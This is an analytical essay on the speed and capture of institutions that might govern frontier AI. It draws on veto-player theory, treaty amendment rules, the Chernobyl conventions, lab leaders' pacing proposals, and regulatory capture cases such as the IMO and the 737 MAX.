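Suppose some governments require developers to give 10 days' notice before releasing a model, and are considering a longer period. All of them must agree to any change. Each government accepts any period that is closer to its ideal than 10 days is. A government that wants 30 days accepts anything between 10 and 50. If a second government wants 20 days, it accepts only 10 to 30, so the two can agree on anything in that range. A third that wants 14 days narrows the range to between 10 and 18. If a fourth wants 8 days, no change is possible.

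A government that wanted 25 days would not have made it harder for the first two to agree, because it would accept anything they could both accept. So the number of veto players matters less than how far apart their positions are. Seven like-minded states may decide faster than two rivals, but adding an eighth with very different views could undo that advantage. Tsebelis's theory fits the atomic talks of 1946 well, since nine other governments on the commission could agree with Washington, but no arrangement suited both Truman and Stalin.

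### The joint-decision trap

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, asked why governments keep joint policies that almost nobody likes. In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988) he compared German federalism with the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. He found that member governments fall into this trap when the central body needs their direct consent and that consent has to be unanimous or nearly so.

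The trap depends on what happens if the members fail to agree. When governments negotiate a new project, failure leaves them without one, so those that want it have a reason to compromise. Once the project exists, failure usually leaves the old rules in place. A government that benefits from those rules loses nothing by refusing to change them. It can also block a switch to majority voting, since that would require its consent.

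Intelsat's interim treaty had no expiry date, so Comsat kept its majority until a replacement took effect in 1973, four years after the talks began. An expiry date would have put more pressure on Comsat, but it might also have left a working satellite system without legal rules. Forethought's draft treaty for AI sets a deadline for replacing its terms, but a deadline helps only if missing it leaves the leading member worse off.

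### What 27 vetoes do to a proposal

If each of the EU's 27 members independently had a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. It would be about 70% for ITER's seven members and about 1 in 20,000 for the UN's 193.

Majority voting makes agreement much more likely. If each of the 27 members had only a 75% chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it about once in 2,400 attempts, but at least 18, or two thirds, would accept it about 89% of the time.

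Real governments do much better than this under unanimity because they bargain. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the terms of the AI panel by consensus, which would be almost impossible according to the calculation. Governments' positions are not independent, because governments watch their allies and dislike being the only one to object. Diplomats also find out about objections in advance and rewrite the text. With 27 members, each with a 0.95 probability of agreeing, diplomats would expect only one or two objectors and could offer each of them something.

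Bargaining takes time and changes what governments agree on. The UN panel is not allowed to discuss military AI. Japan gave up its bid for the ITER site in return for the right to name the first director-general. Once members know that objectors get concessions, more of them have a reason to object. Requiring unanimity therefore tends to produce late, weakened agreements rather than outright failures.

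Qualified-majority rules help international bodies decide faster even when nobody calls a vote, because a government that the others could outvote has less bargaining power. But this doesn't work if the chair refuses to use the rules, as happened in ITER's Council.

### What a delay costs

If the labs' time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/4) during a delay of L months. Ten months would be quick for a treaty. The UN took seventeen months to get from the Global Digital Compact to an appointed panel, and the Commission took just as long to get from announcing the gigafactories to calling for bids.

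| Delay | Time horizon, doubling every 4 months | Time horizon, doubling every 7 months | Epoch index, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | About 6 times as long | 2.7 times | 12 points higher |
| 17 months | 19 times | 5.4 times | 20 points higher |
| 36 months | 512 times | 35 times | 42 points higher |

A 17-month delay looks catastrophic when measured by the horizon, but on the Epoch Capabilities Index it is less than twice as bad as a ten-month delay. Both measures can describe the same progress. If the horizon doubles three times a year while the index rises by 14 points, each doubling adds almost 5 points, so the index behaves roughly like a logarithm of the horizon.

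The choice between them depends on how danger grows. A model that can pursue a task for a week without help may be able to do things that no series of one-hour tasks adds up to, and in that case the last months of a delay are the most dangerous. If every few points on the index add about the same risk, each month costs about as much as the one before. Nobody knows which is nearer the truth. (The 512 in the bottom row also assumes that the trend will hold for three more years, which is far from certain.)

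For an institution that oversees AI labs, a count of missed models may be more useful than either measure. OpenAI has recently released flagship models about eleven weeks apart. At that pace, inspectors would miss about four in ten months and six or seven in seventeen. For an institution that builds its own models, the relevant figure is cost. If the Centre for Future Generations is right that the cost of developing a frontier model multiplies by 3.5 each year, a budget that could pay for one model at the start of a 17-month delay would pay for only about a sixth of one at the end.

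### Changing the rules without a new treaty

Governments have found faster ways to change treaties. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, members have to amend the treaty to add a chemical, and each country has to ratify the amendment. To tighten the limits on a chemical already listed, a meeting of the members can adopt an "adjustment" by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both richer and developing countries. The adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, about six months after they receive formal notice.

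The original treaty only halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons. In 1990 the members agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996. But when they added a new family of chemicals in 2016, the amendment took more than two years to enter into force, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

An AI treaty could use adjustments to change numbers such as the compute threshold above which developers must report a training run. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold in a similar way. But adjustments work only for dangers that the treaty already covers, and many surprises in AI have been of a new kind. The ozone negotiators also had an advantage that AI negotiators may lack, because chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell.

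Shipping offers a more general solution. In the 1960s, amendments to the main treaty on safety at sea took effect only if two thirds of the governments actively accepted them, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 was ever accepted by enough of them. Under the 1974 treaty, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, now adopt most technical amendments by a two-thirds vote, and a government that does nothing counts as having accepted. These amendments fail only if more than a third of the governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

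This procedure, called tacit acceptance, works very well at keeping indifferent governments from holding up a change, but less well against opposition, since a government that objects in time is not bound. A change normally takes at least eighteen months from adoption to entry into force, which is slow by the labs' standards. The members later chose to bring most changes into force only once every four years, so that shipowners could plan.

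### Letting staff decide

An institution can go faster still if its members let technical staff make some decisions. The World Health Organization's director-general can declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts, without a vote of the member states. When the committee split over the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, he waited, then declared the emergency on 30 January.

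A week's hesitation is much shorter than the delays in the table. But the declaration required very little of governments, and many of them took little action until March. Delegating decisions to staff speeds up compliance only if the staff can also give orders, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

Members can also agree beforehand on what will trigger a response. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 will need such triggers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

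The EU's budget rules show how triggers can fail. A deficit above 3% of national income was supposed to start a procedure that could end in a fine. France and Germany both broke the limit, and in November 2003 the finance ministers suspended the procedure against them. Governments had agreed on the limit, but enforcing it still required a vote. In 2011 the EU directly addressed the problem Scharpf had described by making some penalties take effect unless a qualified majority rejects them. Yet when Spain and Portugal failed to correct their deficits in 2016, the EU set their fines at zero.

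A trigger for AI would also need a reliable measurement. If governments had agreed to act when a model's time horizon passed 20 hours, METR could not have told them in May 2026 whether any model had reached that point, because its tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

### Five months after Chernobyl

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Nuclear accidents provide the best evidence for this view.

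The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Government experts met in Vienna that summer and drafted two conventions in about four weeks. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries can request and provide help. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification convention took effect in October and the assistance convention the following February.

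This speed had other causes besides the crisis. Experts at the IAEA had already written voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident, so the negotiators had texts to work from. Each convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and neither required governments to change how they built or ran their reactors. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of power plants until 1994, eight years after the accident, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on penalties.

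So a crisis can speed up agreement on modest duties when somebody has already drafted the text. Even then, the labs' time horizon could have grown about sixfold in the ten months between the explosion and the second convention.

The Hugging Face attack was too mild to have the same effect. Five months later, governments had produced only an incident channel between two countries, an appeal by 22 leaders and many speeches. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says the attack is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt. Waiting for an accident too serious to dismiss is a grim strategy, but drafting the rules in advance takes little effort.

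### When slow decisions are better

Haste can lead to mistakes, as may have happened with the American order against Fable 5, and it can also lock in the wrong rule. The AI Act as first proposed contained no duties for general-purpose models, and the long negotiation gave European lawmakers time to add them after ChatGPT was released.

Decisions that one person can take quickly are also easy to undo. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required companies to report large training runs. A treaty that a dozen parliaments have ratified is much harder to abandon. That durability matters to a company planning a data centre or a government deciding whether to trust a rival.

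Speed is most valuable where errors are easy to correct. An inspector who requests documents or tests a model unnecessarily wastes some time and money. Decisions about voting shares, ownership and the right to ban whole kinds of research are harder to reverse, as Intelsat's members found. A sensible institution would let its staff order tests within days and require its members to deliberate over those decisions.

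### Slowing the labs instead

How much capability grows during a delay depends on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. With a four-month doubling time, capability grows 19-fold during a seventeen-month delay. Either halving the delay or slowing the labs to an eight-month doubling time would reduce that to about 4.4-fold. In 2026 several people inside the labs concluded that slowing the labs might be easier than halving the delay, or at least that somebody should prepare to do it.

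Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would be better off if they cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. A lab that slowed down alone would lose ground to its competitors and might not make the world much safer.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks so many people could sign because they only had to agree that the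 option should exist. In effect, the employees wanted governments to complete the slow stages before an emergency. One signatory added that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

Amodei went further in September. In his view, slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

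1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

The second step would need an exemption from American antitrust law, which normally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. For the third step, Amodei suggests a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He compares it to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and calls it just at the edge of what is possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

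SALT is a discouraging precedent for speed. American and Soviet negotiators took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, to reach the first agreements. The agreements froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both countries went on to add thousands. Similarly, an agreement that limited the compute in a training run could leave labs free to improve their models through better algorithms.

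Amodei knows that the legal route is slow, so he argues that companies should set standards voluntarily while lawmakers work (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). In November he returned to legislation with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants a law that requires risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and that limits how fast AI may take over its own development. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, the proposal would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed one training run.

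The blogger mainly objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either promise, because the company sets the dates and decides which work counts as safety research. Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this, but thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A legal right of entry would be more dependable, but it would first require legislation.

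The Trump administration has shown that it can hold models back. Besides the order against Anthropic, its officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, Fortune (2026) reported. But the administration does not want a general slowdown. After the September summit with China, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

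He also put the American lead at a year or more. Amodei gives a lower estimate, that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Amodei is right, the United States would lose its lead by taking the extra year or two alone, unless export controls on chips also slowed China. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would be shorter than the lead. But if the wait delayed every new generation by its full length while Chinese developers kept going, the lead would be gone after two to six generations.

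## Who captures international institutions

An institution that lets a small staff make decisions can act within days, but a company or government that wants to influence it has fewer people to win over. People who warn that an international AI body would be captured may mean capture by the labs, by the US government or by the body's own officials, and each danger needs a different remedy. For instance, giving every state one vote makes it harder for a single government to dominate, but does little about a company whose employees represent several governments.

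### Industry, leading states and staff

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture by industry in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A government can do things for an industry that no company can do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors, and the industry can offer politicians money and votes in return. The industry's customers seldom resist much. A rule that cost 100 million customers $2 a year each could bring five companies $40 million apiece, so the companies would hire lobbyists and the customers would hardly notice.

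Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire their own regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. In one of his examples, Texas and Louisiana in the 1930s let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more, which put them in competition with the railways.

Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) describes subtler methods that powerful states use. The formal rules of an international body give smaller members a reasonable say, which is why they join. The leading state usually lets those rules operate, but it intervenes informally when something it cares about is at stake. The other members tolerate this because the institution would be worth much less without the leading state. It has to intervene sparingly, or they would lose interest in the institution.

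Stone's main evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where the United States has about a sixth of the votes. He found that borrowers important to the United States tended to get easier terms. Unlike Comsat's control of Intelsat, this kind of influence can't be detected from voting shares.

An institution's staff may also put their own budgets, careers and reputations first. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue in *Rules for the World* (2004) that international officials gain power from their expertise and apparent neutrality, and can become more attached to their procedures than to the purpose those procedures serve. In a mild example, ITER's managers defended an official schedule after their own staff had worked out more realistic ones. IAEA officials face a similar temptation because they promote the technology they inspect.

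### When influence amounts to capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think that people make the accusation too easily. They would want evidence for each of these claims:

- The public interest required a certain policy. The accuser has to say which, precisely enough that others could show the claim to be wrong.
- The actual policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted.
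- The industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

A weak rule therefore does not prove capture, because the regulator may simply lack legal powers. A meeting with lobbyists does not prove it either, because lobbyists are sometimes right. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having. Only strong capture is a reason to abolish an institution or not to create it. The same tests apply to capture by a powerful state or by an institution's own staff, with their interests in place of the industry's.

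### Shipping companies in national delegations

The International Maritime Organization has no say in whom its members send to its meetings. Governments can appoint employees of shipping companies, who have dominated some delegations, according to Transparency International's *Weak governance at UN shipping agency delaying action on climate change*. These delegates can determine their government's position and are not subject to conflict-of-interest rules or a code of conduct.

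The research group InfluenceMap reported in 2017 that 31% of the countries at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had business representatives in their delegations. In 2021 the *New York Times* reported that about one in four delegates came from industry.

Shipowners also have influence through the countries where they register their ships. Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas register half of the world's ships, and they compete to offer low taxes and light regulation. Climate Home News reported in 2018 that these five countries, out of 173 members, provided 43.5% of the IMO's funding. Under the IMO's tacit-acceptance rule, governments whose combined fleets make up half of the world's tonnage can block a technical amendment, so the five could come close to blocking one by themselves.

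The Marshall Islands has unusually good reasons to want lower emissions, because rising seas threaten to flood it. But a private company in Virginia runs its ship registry and had also represented it at the International Maritime Organization (IMO). When Tony de Brum, the foreign minister, went to London in 2015 to ask for a limit on shipping emissions, he found a company representative in his country's seat, according to the *New York Times*.

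In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, governments gave the IMO the task of limiting shipping emissions. It adopted efficiency standards for new ships in 2011, but agreed on a target for the industry's total emissions only in 2018. This comes fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's tests. Governments had said what the public interest required, the delay suited many shipowners, and shipowners were able to cause it. But it is unclear how much of the delay they caused. Large exporters such as Brazil and Saudi Arabia had their own reasons to resist, as did China and India, which thought that rich countries should act first. The evidence that companies captured some of the delegations is stronger than the evidence that they captured the IMO.

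The next big delay came from a government, the United States. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a charge on ships' emissions by 63 votes to 16. The main international shipowners' association supported the plan, though some large owners did not. The United States then threatened countries that backed it with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions, and in October members voted 57 to 49 to postpone adoption for a year. These threats were much cruder than the informal control Stone describes.

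Disclosure would at least help with the company delegates. Transparency International's *Obstacles to reform at UN shipping agency threaten climate goals* (2018) reports that the public often cannot find out what position its delegation took. An international AI agency could require governments to publish their delegates' employers and the positions they take from the start, before anyone has an interest in hiding them.

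### What the labs can offer and withdraw

AI companies have easier ways to influence an overseer than joining delegations. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they don't understand the technology ask for help from people who do, many of whom work for those companies.

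Control over access to models is another source of influence. Most outside evaluators see unreleased models only because a company lets them, so they have a reason to be tactful in their findings if they hope to test future models. A government can exploit the same dependence, as the White House reportedly did when Britain's institute lost its early access.

Overseers also need people and computers. Borrowing staff from companies builds expertise, but von Knebel warns in a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, that it raises the problem of the revolving door, in which people move back and forth between regulators and the firms they regulate. An official who hopes for a job at a lab may go easy on it without any conscious bargain. Donated computing time is useful too, but the donor can decline to renew it. Anthropic has promised the US government both staff and computing time for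 its tests, and the private partners of the European Future AI Initiative will supply part of that laboratory's resources. (A donor has less to gain from a laboratory that regulates nobody.)

AI companies might want to capture an AI regulator, but so might groups that AI may threaten. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to lawyers, teachers, health-care companies and the media. A regulator under these groups' influence would probably be too strict rather than too lenient.

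The best evidence on how the labs influence policy comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. It draws on 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including a congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were in the United States, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

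| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which risks and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and computing power for university researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
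| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events, friendships with journalists | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One of the three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

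The counts show which channels experts noticed, but not how far any of them changed a policy. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the study is good evidence that companies try to influence policy but weak evidence that they succeed. The sample was also small and not random, and the study covered American policy before there were any rules to enforce. Wei and colleagues warn that capture in international institutions may look very different.

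One of its examples does bear on international bodies. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who helped found Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have benefited the company. Lobbyists in Europe also appealed to governments' wish to protect local AI companies. A company that persuades its own government gains that government's vote in Brussels without needing an employee in the delegation.

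### Hassabis's standards body

In 2024 none of Wei's interviewees suggested that companies were trying to capture regulators through the structure of regulatory institutions. By the summer of 2026 the heads of the leading labs were publishing their own designs for a regulator. This is a good reason to read the designs closely, though it doesn't prove they are self-serving.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that supervises stockbrokers, who pay for it, under the eye of a federal agency. The AI version would work roughly as follows:

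1. It chooses a set of benchmarks. A company whose model scores high enough becomes a "Frontier Lab". Models below the frontier are exempt.
2. At first, frontier labs voluntarily submit new models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. It updates the tests, perhaps every quarter.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition for selling a model in the United States.

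The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs. Hassabis wants it to have substantial funding because good testers and large amounts of computing power are expensive, and he expects most of the money to come from industry.

His plan includes some protection against capture. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The labs would help develop the first tests, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret so companies could not train their models to pass them. Federal officials would oversee the body.

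The plan is vaguer about who would control the board. TechCentral reported that independent experts would have a majority, but Hassabis's essay says only that the board "includes" them. FINRA's stricter rules require public members to outnumber industry members. Even there, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports, critics worry that the public members' outlook may gradually shift.

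Industry funding has been compared to the way banks paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that disliked a rating could take its business elsewhere, and the agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage bonds that later failed. A compulsory levy would remove most of the pressure to please the labs, since a lab that failed a test would have to keep paying. The Council on Foreign Relations would go further, letting the labs pay for shared testing equipment but keeping their money away from the people who define what "safe" means.

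Voluntary participation is harder to defend, because a lab could withhold the model that most needed testing. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, told reporters that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis intends it as a temporary stage but does not say who would decide when it ends. If the labs had a say, they could delay that decision indefinitely.

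### Amodei's statutory agency

Amodei wants a regulator more like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The law would require tests of the most powerful models and let the government block or reverse a release. OpenAI's proposal is weaker because its evaluator could not stop a model from going on sale, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

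A statutory agency might not do its own testing. Amodei would accept private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects, which again raises the question of who pays them. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that a pooled fund could. Under its proposals, evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer and might have to wait before taking a job with one. The government could also rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, to discourage labs from looking for the most lenient.

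These are good ideas, and more detailed than anything in Hassabis's essay. But one of the company's options for preventing overreach would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The agency could act only on specified violations, such as missing reports, inadequate evaluations, or a finding of significant danger by the evaluator or the developer itself. If regulators adopted that option, a company that had won over its evaluator would have little to fear from even an independent agency.

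The FAA's own record is mixed, and it shows that statutory powers are of limited use when an agency relies on a company for information. To save time and staff, the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software.

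Both regulators would also be American. Hassabis hopes that the body he proposes will lead to shared international standards, but other governments would have no seat on it. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Stronger safeguards against the labs' influence would not protect other countries from the US government's influence.

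### Many members, immunities and investors

Defenders of multilateral institutions reply that many governments are harder to capture than one. This is true when decisions need a majority, but under consensus a company can block a rule by winning over a single government. Suppose a company has an independent 5% chance of winning over each of 27 governments. Its chance of winning over at least 14 is practically nil, but its chance of winning over at least one is 75%. A large membership therefore protects an institution well against companies that want it to act in their favour, but offers little protection from those that want it to do nothing. Wei's interviewees thought that AI companies mostly wanted weak regulation or none.

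The calculation also assumes that the company has to persuade each government separately, but at the IMO the same industry could place people in many delegations at once.

Treaties can protect an institution's staff as well. Chatham House argues that CERN's privileges and immunities, along with direct contributions from governments, make it better insulated from political pressure than any national laboratory. Immunity generally stops a host country from prosecuting officials for doing their jobs, but it does not prevent a lab from offering them a job later, and it can make incompetent or self-interested officials harder to hold to account. It also does not restrain powerful countries outside the institution. In 2025 the United States, which does not belong to the International Criminal Court, imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges.

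The most persuasive reply is that private labs' internal oversight is no better. The labs need investors' money, and their internal overseers work under that pressure. OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose duty was to the company's mission rather than to its investors, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The board may have been wrong about Altman, but it could not enforce an unpopular decision. An international overseer that was only weakly captured might still do better.

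### Whether faster institutions are easier to capture

If having fewer decision-makers makes an institution both faster and more prone to capture, governments have to choose how much capture to accept in exchange for speed. Some cases fit this theory.

| Case | Who made the main decisions | Speed | Signs of capture | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Mostly one American company | Fast | Strong, by the leading state | Yes |
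| IMF loan to Mexico, 1995 | IMF management and Washington | Fast | Strong, by the leading state | Yes |
| Certification of the 737 MAX | The FAA and Boeing's employees | Fast | Strong, by industry | Yes |
| Human Genome Project | Two funders, five laboratory heads | Fast | Few | No |
| ITER | Seven governments, by consensus | Slow | National interests in contracts and appointments | No |
| IMO on emissions | More than 170 governments | Slow | Strong in some delegations | No |

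The loan to Mexico is the clearest example in favour. Mexico was running out of dollars, and the US government wanted a rescue. The IMF's board approved $17.8 billion, then its largest loan ever, a day after President Clinton announced the package. Several European directors abstained, partly because they had had so little time to consider it. American pressure made the IMF faster. (Mexico recovered and repaid the money, so the decision may have been a good one.)

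Deadlines can have a similar effect. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which in return agrees to target dates for its reviews. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before those dates later had more safety problems than other drugs. The agency disputed their analysis.

ITER and the IMO show that slowness does little to protect an institution from capture. ITER's need for consensus gave each government more opportunities to protect its own manufacturers, and the IMO's large membership gave shipowners more delegations to join. An industry may even want an institution to be slow, as many shipowners probably did. CERN provides little evidence either way, because no industry has had much reason to capture it.

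The number of decision-makers seems to matter less for capture than whom they depend on and who can check their work. Very few people ran the Human Genome Project, but it avoided capture by Celera. Its money came from public funds and a charity, and its daily data releases let others see what it was doing. Boeing, by contrast, paid the people who certified its aircraft.

By that standard, the EU's AI Office is in a fairly good position, because it is publicly funded and the labs cannot legally refuse to answer its questions. But it still relies heavily on what they tell it, and its enforcement powers are too new for anyone to know whether it can resist pressure from the labs.
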